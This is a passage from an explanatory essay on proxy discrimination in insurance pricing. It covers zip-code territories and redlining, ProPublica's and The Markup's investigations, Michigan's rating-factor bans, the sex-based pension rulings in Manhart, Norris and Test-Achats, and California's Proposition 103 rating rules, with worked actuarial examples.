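In the United States an address also predicts race, partly because of redlining, the practice of refusing people loans or insurance because of where they live. The name comes from 1930s maps on which a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, graded city neighbourhoods by mortgage risk and coloured the lowest grade red. Most Black neighbourhoods received that grade. Redlining and other housing discrimination kept many Black families in segregated areas with little investment. Sheila Cockrel, a former Detroit city councillor, told The Markup that the city's high premiums result from this history.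 It is hard to test how much of today's claims cost results from it, but pricing by address will cost Black drivers more wherever their neighbourhoods are expensive to insure.

### How an insurer draws a territory

A single zip code often has too few claims for an insurer to price it reliably, since one serious injury can double the average. Actuaries deal with this by blending local figures with those for a wider area. If a zip code has n claims and full reliability requires N, a common formula gives the local figure a weight of √(n/N), and the wider figure gets the remaining weight. ProPublica reports that California sets the requirement at 6,000 claims. In a zip code with 1,500 claims, the local figure would get a weight of √(1,500/6,000), or 0.5. If local claims averaged $300 a car and the wider area's averaged $200, the insurer would use $250.

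Insurers can also pool neighbouring areas. In California they may group zip codes that lack enough data, and some use a clustering algorithm to form the groups. A 2014 State Farm patent describes dividing a map into a grid and combining each square's data with data from the surrounding squares.

Smoothing of this kind reduces noise, but it also shifts costs between zip codes. A risky zip code in a thinly populated region gets a discount because the insurer averages it with safer neighbours. A risky zip code in a dense city may have enough claims for the insurer to rate it on its own, so its residents pay the full cost of that risk. ProPublica found that the California insurers with the widest racial gaps in price all pooled zip codes in this way.

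The size of the unit matters for a similar reason. If an insurer sets one price for a whole county, drivers in the parts that are cheaper to insure subsidise drivers in the more expensive parts. If it sets a price for each mile-wide square instead, most of that subsidy disappears, but two people on opposite sides of a road can pay very different amounts.

### Premiums compared with claims

Higher premiums in minority neighbourhoods could simply reflect higher claims. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, tested this with Consumer Reports in 2017 and published the results as *Minority Neighborhoods Pay Higher Car Insurance Premiums Than White Areas With the Same Risk*. The newsroom asked every state for insurers' payouts by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them. For each zip code, it divided all insurers' liability payouts by the number of insured cars to get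 an average loss per car. It then looked up what each company would charge one imaginary customer, a 30-year-old female teacher with excellent credit, a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry.

For each company, ProPublica fitted two curves that predicted the premium from the average loss, one for minority zip codes and one for the rest. In Illinois and Missouri, a zip code counted as minority if more than half its residents belonged to minorities. In Texas and California the threshold was two-thirds, and California's definition also required low incomes and many uninsured drivers. ProPublica then compared the two curves in the riskier zip codes, where losses were above $250 a car, or $200 in Illinois.

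In Illinois, 33 of 34 companies charged over 10% more in minority zip codes than in other zip codes with similar losses. So did 21 of 25 in Missouri, 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California. These counts make the pattern look a little broader than it is, because many companies share an owner. For example, the eight in California belong to three insurance groups.

Within Chicago, only eight companies had gaps above 10%, and several had almost none. The 1972 law probably helped, but it didn't address price differences between the city and its suburbs. Many insurers charged one price across the city that was higher than in suburbs with similar risk, according to ProPublica's *Chicago Area Disparities in Car Insurance Premiums*.

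Insurance Journal (2017) reported that the insurance industry and the insurance regulators of California and Illinois called the findings inaccurate. They objected mainly that ProPublica had compared the premium of one imaginary careful driver with the claims of everyone in the zip code. James Lynch of the Insurance Information Institute, an industry body, argued in *I.I.I.: Why ProPublica Auto Insurance Report Is Inaccurate, Unfair and Irresponsible* (2017) that the two were not comparable.

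The objection has some force. Suppose insurers pay an average of $300 a car in claims in each of two zip codes, in one because the roads are dangerous and in the other because more residents drive recklessly. A careful driver is more likely to have an accident on the dangerous roads, so an insurer would be right to charge her more there. ProPublica's method would count the difference in her premiums as unexplained by risk.

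In a reply printed by Carrier Management (2017) and also posted as *Auto Insurance Industry Attacks Story about African-Americans Paying Higher Premiums*, ProPublica and Consumer Reports called Lynch's analysis flawed and said the industry had been able to review their data and method before publication. ProPublica had also repeated its analysis with 44 customer profiles and got similar results. This shows that the result wasn't peculiar to the Camry driver, but it doesn't answer the objection, because each comparison still sets one kind of driver's premiums against all drivers' claims.

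ProPublica acknowledged that some of its curves fit the data poorly. For the Allstate, American Family and Geico companies in Illinois, average losses explained only 6% to 13% of the variation in premiums across minority zip codes. ProPublica interpreted this to mean that premiums have little to do with risk. It could also mean that a statewide average doesn't accurately reflect each company's risk. ProPublica could check this for one insurer, Nationwide, which had disclosed its own losses in a California filing. With those figures, the gap at Nationwide's subsidiary Allied grew from 14% to 21%.

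Evidence from one insurer can't settle the question for the others, but it counts against the idea that better data would make the gap vanish. The Illinois result is also hard to dismiss, because nearly every company showed a gap in the same direction. Huang and Hooker's audit of 34 Illinois insurers tested for proxies instead and flagged 16 insurers. A proper test would use each insurer's own claims from drivers like the one it is quoting for, which regulators can get more easily than journalists.

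### How much location counts in Illinois

A newer Illinois study, ORCAA's *Auto Insurance Rates* (2026), shows how much an address can change a premium. The office of the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, took the study's tables of relativities from insurers' filings and gave them to ORCAA, an algorithm-auditing firm. Giannoulias is campaigning to ban credit scores, zip codes and age over 65 as rating factors, so the study comes from one side of the argument, though the filings are public.

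ORCAA compared Harvey, a suburb of Chicago whose zip code is 65% Black, with Warsaw, a small town whose zip code is 1% Black. The average relativity for bodily injury cover was 1.589 in Harvey and 0.618 in Warsaw, so the same driver would pay 2.57 times as much in Harvey. The ratio for property damage was 1.67.

Because insurers multiply their factors together, these differences compound. Drivers aged 70 to 74 pay 1.22 times as much for property damage cover as those aged 55 to 59, so a 70-year-old in Harvey would pay about twice as much as a 55-year-old in Warsaw. ORCAA mistakenly applies this ratio to a base rate of $100 and gets a premium of $204, but the ratio is between two customers' premiums, not between a premium and the base rate. Under ORCAA's own relativities, the older driver would pay about $142 and the younger one about $70.

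ORCAA chose Harvey and Warsaw from near the two ends of the price range and did not look at claims. The comparison therefore shows how much insurers let location affect prices, but not whether the difference is justified or how closely prices follow race across the state.

### Michigan bans the zip code

In 2019 Michigan, then the most expensive state for car insurance, changed its law to lower premiums, mainly by letting drivers buy limited medical cover instead of the unlimited cover it had required. The legislature also banned insurers from basing car rates on sex, marital status, home ownership, education, occupation, credit score or "the postal zone in which the insured resides", under section 2111 of the Michigan Legislature's *The Insurance Code of 1956*.

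The next clause allows insurers to group risks by territory, whatever the rest of the law provides. Section 2111 also contains something like a list of approved factors, such as mileage and the make of the car. But its last clause lets insurers use other factors that reflect expected losses and fit the purposes of the act, so in practice the section works mostly as a list of prohibited factors.

Reporters at The Markup and Outlier Media, a Detroit newsroom, read the filings of the state's seven largest car insurers to see what had changed. The Markup's *How We Investigated Car Insurance Loopholes in Michigan* (2024) describes the new territories. The table covers the five insurers whose maps the reporters could match to census data. Its last three columns give the share of each population living in the most expensive fifth of an insurer's territories.

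| Insurer | Territories before | Territories after | All residents | Black residents | White residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allstate | Zip codes | 78,015 grid squares | 34% | 69% | 28% |
| Auto Club | Counties | Census tracts | 15% | 58% | 7% |
| Citizens | Census block groups | Census block groups | 15% | 57% | 7% |
| Liberty Mutual | Zip codes | 83 counties | 50% | 76% | 41% |
| State Farm | Zip codes | About 176,700 grid squares | 17% | 62% | under 10% |

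The entry for Auto Club before the reform is doubtful, because Bridge Magazine reported in 2019 that AAA, the brand Auto Club sells under, was already using census tracts, which are areas of about 4,000 people. Citizens did not use zip codes before the reform, and its block groups are smaller than census tracts.

Allstate replaced zip codes with a grid of squares, but the old zip codes still largely determined its prices. To avoid large changes in customers' bills, it calculated each square's price from the old zip code prices. Of the price jumps of at least 10% between neighbouring squares, 84% fell along the census version of a zip code boundary.

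State Farm's grid lets prices differ sharply over short distances. Eight Mile Road separates Detroit from its northern suburbs. The reporters matched each State Farm square within a mile south of the road to its nearest neighbour on the north side. In 80% of the pairs, the location part of the price was higher in Detroit, and in half of those it was at least 50% higher. On average, 88% of residents in the Detroit squares were Black, compared with 50% across the road. Race doesn't account for the whole pattern, since prices also jumped between majority-Black neighbourhoods on either side.

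The Markup could compare only Allstate and Liberty Mutual before and after the reform. For both insurers, the share of Black residents living in the most expensive fifth of territories rose by two percentage points. But that fifth is based on the number of territories rather than population, so redrawing the map changes how many people live in it. For Liberty Mutual, the share of white residents living there rose from 26% to 41%, because counties lump cheap areas together with expensive ones. The two-point rise is therefore weak evidence by itself that the new territories made things worse for Black drivers. The more useful finding is that most Black residents still lived where location added most to the price.

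The insurers replied that the analysis left out the cost of claims in each area, and the state regulator, which had approved all the filings, made the same objection. The Markup accepted that it had not examined losses, but it did test two of the usual explanations for the racial pattern. Removing theft-related cover barely changed the pattern for four of the five insurers. Population density did not explain it either. In Auto Club's most densely populated areas, over 70% of Black residents lived in the most expensive territories, compared with about 25% of white residents. Neither test covers lawsuits, repair costs or uninsured drivers, so Detroit's prices could still reflect the cost of claims there.

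### Credit and the other banned inputs

The ban on credit scores had even less effect than the ban on zip codes. According to The Markup, none of the seven insurers had been using credit scores before the reform. They had used insurance scores, which the ban does not cover. Another chapter of *The Insurance Code of 1956* defines a credit score as a number from 300 to 850 that a credit bureau assigns to measure credit risk, and it defines insurance scores separately.

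The bans on using marital status and home ownership seem to have held for car insurance. The Markup's examples of insurers still using these factors come from motorcycle policies, which the reform does not cover, so its conclusion that insurers could get around every ban in some way is too strong for cars. Education is a mixed case because the law restricts rating factors but not discounts, and five insurers gave discounts to full-time students with good grades.

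The inputs that survived were the ones with a close substitute. Insurers that can't use zip codes can use census tracts, which the legislature had expressly allowed, but they have no similar replacement for asking whether someone is married.

### Premiums in Detroit

The average premium in Detroit fell at first, from $6,314 in 2019 to $5,146 soon after the reform took effect, while the state average fell from $3,106 to $2,535, according to Rosanes in *Report finds Michigan auto insurance rates remain high despite reform law*. Both fell by 18%, so Detroit drivers still paid about twice the state average.

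If the bans on inputs had worked as supporters hoped, Detroit drivers should have gained more than drivers in the rest of Michigan. *Building on Michigan's Auto Insurance Reform Law* (Nothaft and Cooney, 2021), a study from the University of Michigan's Poverty Solutions programme, concluded that the reform had lowered premiums for everyone but "did nothing to reduce discriminatory pricing by race", because insurers replaced the banned factors with proxies. It recommended that Michigan prescribe which factors insurers must use and how much weight each gets, as California does.

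Much of the early saving did not last. In 2022 the regulator approved a 12% increase for Allstate, and Citizens asked to raise prices by more than 10% around Detroit while cutting them by more than 10% in the south of central Michigan, Michigan Public (2022) reported. In 2024 Nothaft told The Markup that rates were back where they had been before the reform. The reform may still have saved drivers money, because premiums rose across the country. A state-commissioned analysis from December 2025 put the average saving at $357 a year compared with what drivers would otherwise have paid, according to Cueto (2026), in *Insurance group urges Michigan Senate to reject auto rate bill*, and Michigan is no longer the most expensive state. The price-comparison site MoneyGeek still puts full cover in Detroit at slightly more than twice the state average.

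Legislators knew about the gap in the law. A proposal in the state House to ban the use of territory for some types of cover failed during the debate in May 2019. A separate bill, *MI SB0499*, would have replaced the ban on postal zones with a ban on any grouping of car insurance risks by territory. Even that ban might not have equalised what Black and white drivers pay. Washington, D.C., forbids all pricing by location, and a report by its insurance department found that Black policyholders there still paid more on average and also cost insurers more in claims.

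### Banning an input or banning a use of it

A New York bill is meant to avoid Michigan's problem by covering smaller areas as well. Assembly Bill 10524, introduced on 6 March 2026, would stop insurers from using credit scores, education, income, home ownership and certain other factors to set premiums. It would also stop them from using zip codes, or any smaller territory, unless they tie the territory specifically to rates of accidents or car crime. Location could change a premium by no more than 25%. The bill was still in committee in spring 2026, according to Insurance Business' *New York proposes credit score ban, zip code limits in auto insurance* (2026).

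This wording would cover State Farm's grid and Auto Club's census tracts, but apparently not Liberty Mutual's counties. The exception for accident rates is also wide, since insurers say that accidents are a large part of what territory measures, so the 25% cap may matter more than the restriction. If the cap applies to both increases and discounts, the largest ratio between two places would be 1.25 to 0.75, or 1.67. ORCAA found a ratio of 2.57 for bodily injury cover in Illinois. The bill also includes an outcome test, which would require insurers to show that their pricing has no disparate impact by race, sex or several other characteristics.

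An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, forbids employers to use zip codes as a proxy for protected classes. Employers may still use zip codes for other purposes, such as checking whether an applicant lives close enough to be on call.

The Illinois clause is narrower than a ban on the input and harder to enforce. A New York regulator could find a forbidden territory by reading an insurer's filing, but in Illinois somebody has to establish how the employer used the zip code in its decision. An employer that screens applicants by commuting distance may exclude mostly Black neighbourhoods without thinking about race, and whether that counts as using a proxy depends on which definition a court adopts. The clause also names only zip codes, so an employer that used census tracts in the same way would fall under the general rules against discrimination instead.

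## Sex in pensions, annuities and car insurance

Women live longer than men on average, and pension funds and insurers have long openly charged or paid them differently for that reason. Because the input is sex itself, a regulator does not have to prove that a proxy is in use, as it would if it suspected that a zip code was being used in place of race. Courts in the United States and Europe ended some of these practices without disputing the statistics.

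### Equal pensions in Los Angeles and Arizona

The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power ran its own pension fund, which paid men and women equal monthly pensions. The department expected its 2,000 female employees to live a few years longer than its 10,000 male employees and collect more payments, so it took 14.84% more out of women's pay than out of men's. In 1973 a group of the women sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids an employer to discriminate against "any individual" because of sex, race, color, religion or national origin.

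In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court agreed with the women, although it refused to order refunds. Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, accepted that women as a class outlive men, but he pointed out that many women die earlier than the average man. Such a woman would take home less pay throughout her career and get nothing back for it in retirement. He compared her to a tall woman who applies for a job that requires height. An employer can't turn her down just because women are too short on average. "Even a true generalization about the class", he wrote, is not a good enough reason to disqualify someone it doesn't fit.

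The Department said that it was charging for longevity, not sex. Stevens replied that it had predicted longevity from sex alone, which is a poor way to separate long-lived people from short-lived ones. The Department also said that men would otherwise subsidise women. Stevens thought that such subsidies were common in group insurance. For example, healthy workers help to pay for the care of sick ones, and unmarried workers help to pay for the pensions of married ones, who tend to live longer. The Department also charged men and women the same for a death benefit, which by its own reasoning overcharged women, since they live longer on average.

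The cost to men depends on how many women are in the fund. Suppose a man contributes 100 and a woman with the same salary contributes 114.84. A single rate for these 12,000 employees would be about 102.5, so men would pay 2.5% more and women 10.8% less. With equal numbers of men and women, the single rate would be 107.4. These figures may overstate what men would lose, because the fund also paid benefits to survivors, and a man's widow usually collects for longer than a woman's widower.

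Arizona's retirement plan for state employees treated men and women alike until they retired. Employees could set aside part of their pay and later use it to buy an annuity, a contract that pays a monthly sum for life, from insurers the state had selected. Education Week (1983) reported that one employee, Nathalie Norris, discovered she would get $320 a month, while a man would get $354 for the same investment. In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that paying women less was as unacceptable as charging them more.

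Arizona argued that the two annuities were worth the same. To value an annuity, an actuary multiplies each monthly payment by the chance that the buyer will live to collect it, discounts it for interest, and adds up the results. Ignoring interest, if women collect payments for 10.6% longer, $320 a month for a woman is worth the same as $354 a month for a man. Justice Marshall answered that the values match only if the actuary uses separate survival tables for women and men, which was the practice in dispute. With a single table, Norris's annuity was worth about 10% less than a man's.

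Both rulings apply to employers, not to insurers. *Manhart* expressly allowed an employer to give each retiree an equal sum to spend on the open market, where insurers could still use separate tables for men and women. Arizona tried to rely on this exception but failed, because it had chosen the insurers itself and employees in the plan could invest only with them. Marshall also pointed out that Arizona had asked bidders to quote separate rates for men and women. The University of Minnesota, by contrast, had got two insurers to agree to sell annuities to its employees at a single rate.

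### Is every rating factor a group average?

Chief Justice Burger, joined by Justice Rehnquist, dissented in *Manhart* and defended the use of separate actuarial tables for men and women. He wrote that insurers had used them since at least 1843 and that the statistics had held up. An employer can find out whether a particular woman is able to lift heavy loads, but not how long she will live, and by the time anyone can show that the table was wrong about her, she has finished paying. Burger argued that using the table treats women "as individually as it is possible to do", and that sex also captures all the causes of long life that nobody can measure separately.

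An actuary could say much the same about any rating factor. Most drivers with very low credit scores, for example, make no collision claim in a given year, so they pay extra for accidents they didn't have. If a true average could never justify a price, insurers would have to charge everyone the same. But a flat price is also based on an average. A man who pays the Department's single rate pays for the average lifespan of 12,000 people, many of whom will outlive him.

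The point about individuals can't support the ruling by itself, though it is the most quoted part. Stevens accepted the use of group averages, and he was happy for a pension fund to group smokers with non-smokers. He objected to groups defined by the characteristics that Congress had listed in Title VII, and he said that fairness between such groups was a matter of policy for the legislature. The Court was therefore enforcing a list of prohibited characteristics. The example of the tall woman shows why someone might want sex on that list, but not why age or marital status should be left off it.

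A worse problem for the actuarial argument is that Burger's reasoning would seem to permit separate tables by race. A white baby born in the United States in 1973 could expect to live 72.2 years and a nonwhite baby 65.9, so an employer who used such tables would be relying on sound statistics about something it couldn't test in advance. Burger answered in a footnote that the case had nothing to do with race, because the legal exemption he relied on applied only to sex. That may be right as a reading of the statute, but it gives no reason why one accurate average is acceptable and the other isn't. Marshall used the same comparison in *Norris*, adding that some job skills also can't be tested before hiring, and that nobody thinks an employer may use race or sex to guess at them.

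Burger's argument is more convincing in a narrower form, that insurers should be able to use sex when nothing else is available. Arizona's insurers still had other factors they could use, since their tables took no account of smoking, drinking, weight, medical history or family history. Stevens thought that a significant part of the difference in lifespan between men and women might come from men smoking more, and an insurer can ask people whether they smoke. Some of the difference would probably remain after insurers had asked every sensible question, and for that part Burger was right that they have no better information to use.

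### The European ruling

In Europe, legislators adopted equal pricing before the courts got involved. Under the "unisex rule" in Article 5(1) of Directive 2004/113, an EU law on equal treatment in goods and services, using sex in insurance calculations must not lead to different premiums or benefits for individuals. But Article 5(2) let member states keep proportionate differences where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Every member state used this exemption for at least one kind of insurance.

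The Belgian consumer group Test-Achats and two individuals challenged the Belgian law that relied on the exemption. On 1 March 2011, in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down Article 5(2) itself, with effect from 21 December 2012. The judges reasoned mostly from the directive's own text:

1. The purpose of the directive, as far as insurance is concerned, is to apply unisex premiums and benefits.
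2. Its preamble calls the states' option an exemption from that rule. The legislators must therefore have regarded men and women as being in comparable situations when they buy insurance.
3. The exemption had no end date, so a state could keep unequal prices forever. That works against the directive's purpose and is incompatible with the equality articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

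The judges' reasoning does not depend on whether sex predicts claims. It is narrower than the argument of the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule. She had concluded that risk factors based on sex were incompatible with the principle of equal treatment, according to EUbusiness. The judges relied on what the legislators had assumed, so a legislature that assumed something else could presumably have written a different law.

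The European Commission said in its *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) that insurers could keep using age and disability. The legislators had never treated a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old as comparable buyers of life insurance, so charging them differently needed no exemption. People choose neither their age nor their sex, and the two get different treatment because the law lists them differently.

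The Commission also said that the ruling did not affect occupational pensions, where a separate directive allows different benefits for men and women if actuarial data justify them. But insurers in the EU must ignore sex when they sell annuities to the public. This is almost the reverse of the position in the United States, where *Norris* required equal benefits in employers' plans but let insurers go on selling sex-based annuities to the public.

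### What the guidelines leave open

The ruling did not stop insurers from using sex altogether. The European Commission listed several uses that remain lawful:

- An insurer may use sex when calculating its reserves, checking the overall mix of its customers and buying reinsurance, as long as no individual's price or benefit depends on it.
- It may aim its advertising at men or at women.
- It may take sex into account when interpreting medical information, because a family history of breast cancer, for example, means something different for a woman than for a man.

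An insurer may also use inputs correlated with sex if they are "true risk factors in their own right". In the Commission's example, an insurer may charge more for a powerful engine even if more men than women drive powerful cars, but it may not set car premiums by the driver's height or weight. More generally, a neutral input that puts one sex at a disadvantage is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it.

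This test works well for an input like height, which would predict car claims mainly by indicating who is a man. It works less well for engine size, which can be both a true risk factor and a proxy for sex. A bigger engine may cause some accidents. If men also have more accidents for other reasons, a model without sex as an input will attribute some of that difference to engine size, just as the credit-only model in the worked example overcharged for poor credit. The guidelines cover whether engine size is a genuine risk factor, but not whether the insurer has given it the right relativity.

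The problem grows with the number of inputs. Suppose that half of an insurer's customers are men and that being a man adds 100 a year to expected claims. If the insurer's model doesn't use sex as an input, the insurer will in effect charge each customer 100 times the probability that someone with the same inputs is a man. If the only input is engine size, and 60% of men and 20% of women have large engines, men will pay about 17 more than women on average from this charge, on top of any real effect of the engine. A longer list of inputs might split the customers into two equal groups, one 90% men and the other 90% women. The average difference would then be 64, so prices would include almost two-thirds of the sex difference in expected claims, even if every input on the list passed the Commission's test.

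Denuit, Michaelides and Trufin (2026), in *Balance and Fairness through Multicalibration in Nonlife Insurance Pricing*, read the guidelines in much the same way. An insurer can't use an input that has no effect on claims and is merely correlated with sex, but it can use a real risk factor that discriminates indirectly, and their examples are engine power and distance driven. Statisticians have methods for keeping such an input while removing the part of its effect that comes from sex, but the guidelines don't require them.

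Denuit and colleagues also describe how European insurers use two prices. The commercial premium is what the customer pays, and it ignores sex. The technical premium is the insurer's best internal estimate of what the customer will cost, and it generally takes sex into account. By comparing the two, an insurer can tell which customers pay more than it expects them to cost. It may also direct its advertising at one sex, so it can lawfully seek out the customers it expects to profit from. A machine-learning system that chooses who sees an advertisement could do this without anyone deciding to target men or women.

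Not every insurer can compare the two prices, because, as Boonen and colleagues noted, many stopped collecting data on sex after the ban.

### What removing sex does to car premiums

Sex has a less consistent effect in car insurance than in annuities. In 1984 Wallace estimated that removing sex from car pricing in Michigan would raise premiums for single women under 25 by at most 21%, lower them for single men under 25 by at most 15%, and raise them for adults in general by about 4%. But according to Hunstad, who cites these figures, Wallace's data did not separate the effect of sex from the effects of inflation, surcharges for bad driving records, the removal of marital status and changes to the age factors.

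Hunstad's own estimate, for one large insurer in California, allowed for all the other rating factors. If the insurer stopped using sex, marital status and age but still used the number of years a driver had been licensed, which is a close substitute for age, premiums for bodily injury cover would fall by 9% for single men under 25 and by 3% for single women under 25, and rise by 1% for everyone aged 25 or over.

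Young married women and young married men would both pay 11% more, so the increase can't come mainly from unisex pricing. It more likely comes from losing a discount for being married. Young single women would pay less, even though they too would lose any discount for being women. A law that removes several inputs at once can therefore help people who would be worse off if it removed only one.

Later figures from California better isolate the effect of sex. For three decades, sex was an optional factor on the state's approved list for rating car insurance. In October 2018 the insurance commissioner, Dave Jones, proposed removing it with effect from 1 January 2019. The California Department of Insurance's *Gender Non-Discrimination in Automobile Insurance Rating* (2018) estimated the effect from the filings of 17 large insurers that together had 64% of the market.

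| Driving experience | Change in women's premiums | Change in men's premiums |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 years | +6.0% (+$59 a year) | −5.4% (−$59) |
| 4–8 years | +2.8% (+$27) | −2.6% (−$27) |
| 9 years or more | −0.7% (−$7) | +0.7% (+$7) |
| All drivers | −0.1% (−$1) | +0.1% (+$1) |

Judging by the figures, new male drivers had been paying about 12% more than new female drivers, while experienced women had been paying slightly more than experienced men. Experienced drivers make up most of the market, so the overall change is almost nothing. The average also doesn't show that some insurers had found women to be a higher risk than similar men, while others had found the opposite. The department took these conflicting findings as a sign that sex was no longer substantially related to claims.

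The department also argued that drivers can't control their sex. Insurers had reported that phone distraction was one of the main causes of more frequent and more costly accidents, and the department said that men and women were equally prone to it. From January 2019 Californians could also choose "nonbinary" on a driving licence, and insurers had no claims history from which to price this third category. The department doubted that they ever would, because the group was small and varied. This last reason would have applied even if sex had still been a strong predictor.

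The estimates are projections that assume each insurer would replace its separate relativities for men and women with their average. The proposed rule pushed insurers towards that result. Each insurer had to delete sex from its existing plan, keep the relativities of factors that it had not combined with sex, and adjust the base rate so that total premiums stayed the same. Insurers did not refit their models, so no other input could pick up the effect of sex at that stage. An insurer could let other factors pick it up in a later plan, but only factors on California's list. European insurers had no such list and were free to search for new inputs. The California Department of Insurance said, however, that removing sex might have indirect effects through factors such as location or owning several cars, and that it had no data to assess them.

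This method was also cheap. The department put the cost to the whole industry at $2.2 million, or about $12,600 for each revised plan.

### Adverse selection and who pays

Insurers often warn that a unisex price will drive away the customers it overcharges. Supporters of the Department argued in *Manhart* that men would leave the pension plan, or even their jobs, to get a better pension elsewhere. Stevens replied that the Department had charged men and women equal contributions for pensions since 1975, and for death benefits even longer, and could point to no adverse selection. He thought the reason was obvious, since employees could leave the plan only by resigning, and few would resign over a slightly overpriced benefit.

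The Arizona plan was easier to leave. A man could take his savings as a lump sum and buy an annuity on the open market, where insurers still used separate tables for men and women. If the plan had equal numbers of men and women, a single rate based on the figures in Norris's case would pay everyone about $336 a month. A man who stayed would get $18 a month less than the $354 he could have had, and a woman would get $16 more than the $320 women got before. If men left, the average lifespan of the remaining members would rise, and the payment would fall towards $320. Tax might keep men in the plan, because an employee who took a lump sum owed tax on all of it at once.

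Arizona's experience provides little evidence of how many men would have left. By August 1978 only ten women in the plan had retired, four of them with a lifetime annuity. According to Justice Powell's dissent in *Norris*, the state stopped offering annuities after it lost in the court of appeals. Employees who wanted a lifetime income then had to withdraw their savings, pay the tax and buy an annuity elsewhere, probably at a sex-based price. A ruling meant to help women could therefore leave some of them paying tax as well as the old price. Marshall answered that other employers had found insurers willing to offer a single rate.

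Powell also cited Department of Labor estimates that equal benefits would cost at least an additional $85 million to $93 million a year if plans could comply by merging their tables, and $428 million to $676 million if they had to raise women's benefits to the level of men's. Merging the tables would cost much less because men would pay for most of the change through smaller annuities.

Under a rule that covers every insurer, like the European one, men cannot switch to an annuity priced by sex. But they can still choose between contracts, and insurers can design contracts with that choice in mind. For example, an insurer could offer one annuity that stops at death and another that keeps paying the buyer's heirs if the buyer dies within ten years. The payments to heirs are worth more to people who expect to die early, so men are more likely to choose the second annuity. The insurer can then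 price each contract for the people who buy it, without asking anyone's sex.

If 70% of men and 30% of women in the Arizona example chose the guarantee, the insurer could pay about $343 a month on contracts with the guarantee, ignoring its cost, and $329 on contracts without it. Women would then receive about $334 on average, so their gain from the unisex rule would shrink from $16 to $14. The gain would shrink further if the contracts divided men from women more sharply. A regulator could prevent this by requiring every insurer to sell only one standard annuity, but that would take away a choice that some buyers value for reasons unrelated to sex, such as having children to provide for.

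## California's approved list and the driving data it excludes

Insurers in California may price car insurance only with rating factors that the state has approved, so the insurance commissioner was able to end the use of sex in pricing simply by deleting it from the approved list. The rule comes from Proposition 103, a ballot measure that voters passed in November 1988. Before then, insurers set their own rates without the commissioner's approval.

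The California Court of Appeal's *Ison v. Lara* (2026) quotes the measure's text. Insurers must determine car premiums by applying these factors "in decreasing order of importance":

1. the driver's safety record
2. the number of miles driven each year
3. the number of years of driving experience
4. other factors that the commissioner adopts by regulation and that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss

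Insurers have to use the first three factors and may choose among the rest. Using any factor without approval counts as unfair discrimination. The legislature needs a two-thirds majority to amend the measure. Commissioners issued emergency and interim regulations starting in 1989 and adopted permanent ones in 1996.

Section 2632.5 of those regulations lists the optional factors. Some describe the car, including its type, performance, and features such as engine size, safety devices and the cost of repairs. Others describe how a household uses its cars: the type of use, the share of the driving that the rated driver does, and whether the household has several cars. An insurer may also consider the driver's academic standing, driver training, marital status and smoking, and the characteristics of secondary drivers. It may reward customers for staying with the company or for holding other policies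 with it. The last two factors, which together account for territory, are the frequency and severity of claims in the area where the car is kept.

The list leaves out credit scores, education and occupation, so they need no separate ban. Section 2632.4 of the California Code of Regulations also prohibits any factor based even partly on race, language, religion, age or several other characteristics. Yet insurers must use years of driving experience, which is a close substitute for age, so an approved list can include an obvious proxy if the people who write it want it there.

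### Analysing one factor at a time

A generalized linear model fits all its inputs together, so correlated inputs share the variation they explain. California instead requires sequential analysis. Under Section 2632.7 of the same code, an insurer analyses the safety record first, then mileage, then experience, then the optional factors. It can put the optional factors in any order, except that the claims frequency and severity of the area come last. Each factor may explain only the variation in claims that earlier factors left unexplained.

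Suppose an insurer has 100 new drivers, of whom 90 are unmarried, and 100 experienced drivers, of whom 40 are unmarried. Expected claims per driver are 400 a year, plus 200 if the driver is new and 100 if the driver is unmarried. The insurer analyses experience first and finds that new drivers cost 690 on average and experienced ones 440. The gap is 250 instead of 200 because new drivers are more often unmarried. When the insurer then analyses marital status, the remaining gap between unmarried and married drivers is only about 73 instead of 100.

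| Driver | Expected claims | Price after sequential analysis |
|---|---|---|
| New, unmarried | 700 | 715 |
| New, married | 600 | 643 |
| Experienced, unmarried | 500 | 465 |
| Experienced, married | 400 | 393 |

This is the same omitted-variable bias that overstated the cost of poor credit in the first worked example, but here the regulator wants it. The rule assigns the mandatory factor all of the effect that the two factors could share. As a result, a married new driver pays 43 more than she costs to insure, partly because most new drivers are single. The rule reduces territory's measured effect the most because territory comes last.

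### Measuring a factor's weight

Analysing a factor first doesn't guarantee that it will affect premiums most. If safe and unsafe drivers in an insurer's portfolio differ little in cost, the safety record will barely change premiums even when the insurer analyses it first. Hunstad reports that some people thought the order of analysis was enough to satisfy Proposition 103, while others thought the law was about how much each factor changes what people pay. The second reading requires a way to measure a factor's influence, which the proposition did not provide.

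Hunstad, a researcher at the state's insurance department, compared two candidate methods using the mileage factor described earlier, with relativities of 0.50, 0.75, 1.00, 1.20 and 1.60. The Single Omit method calculates each car's premium with and without the factor, then averages the differences over all the cars to get the factor's weight. In Hunstad's example, the first car's premium falls from $78.00 to $58.50, a difference of $19.50, and the difference for the second car is $106.87. The final weight is the average of the two, 63.185.

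The Average Class method needs only the table of relativities. The steps between neighbouring categories are 0.25, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.40, so the weight is their average, 0.275. This number is quick to calculate but easy to manipulate. When relativities rise from each category to the next, the steps add up to the difference between the lowest and highest, so the weight depends only on those two relativities and the number of categories.

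Suppose 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of cars fall into the five mileage categories. The insurer could merge the first four into one, with a relativity of 0.93, and keep 1.60 for the fifth. The Average Class weight would rise from 0.275 to 0.67, even though mileage would make less difference to most people's premiums. Hunstad warned about this trick and concluded that the method would work only if the state standardised the categories.

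The formula now in force, in Section 2632.8 of the California Code of Regulations, falls between the two. For each category, the insurer takes the distance between the category's relativity and the average, multiplies it by the category's share of cars and by the base rate, and adds up the results. With a base rate of $400, the five-category mileage factor has a weight of 0.20 × $400, or $80. The two-category version has a weight of $48, so merging categories no longer raises the weight. The formula also treats all customers alike, whereas under Single Omit the second car in Hunstad's example counts more than five times as much as the first, mainly because its premium is much higher.

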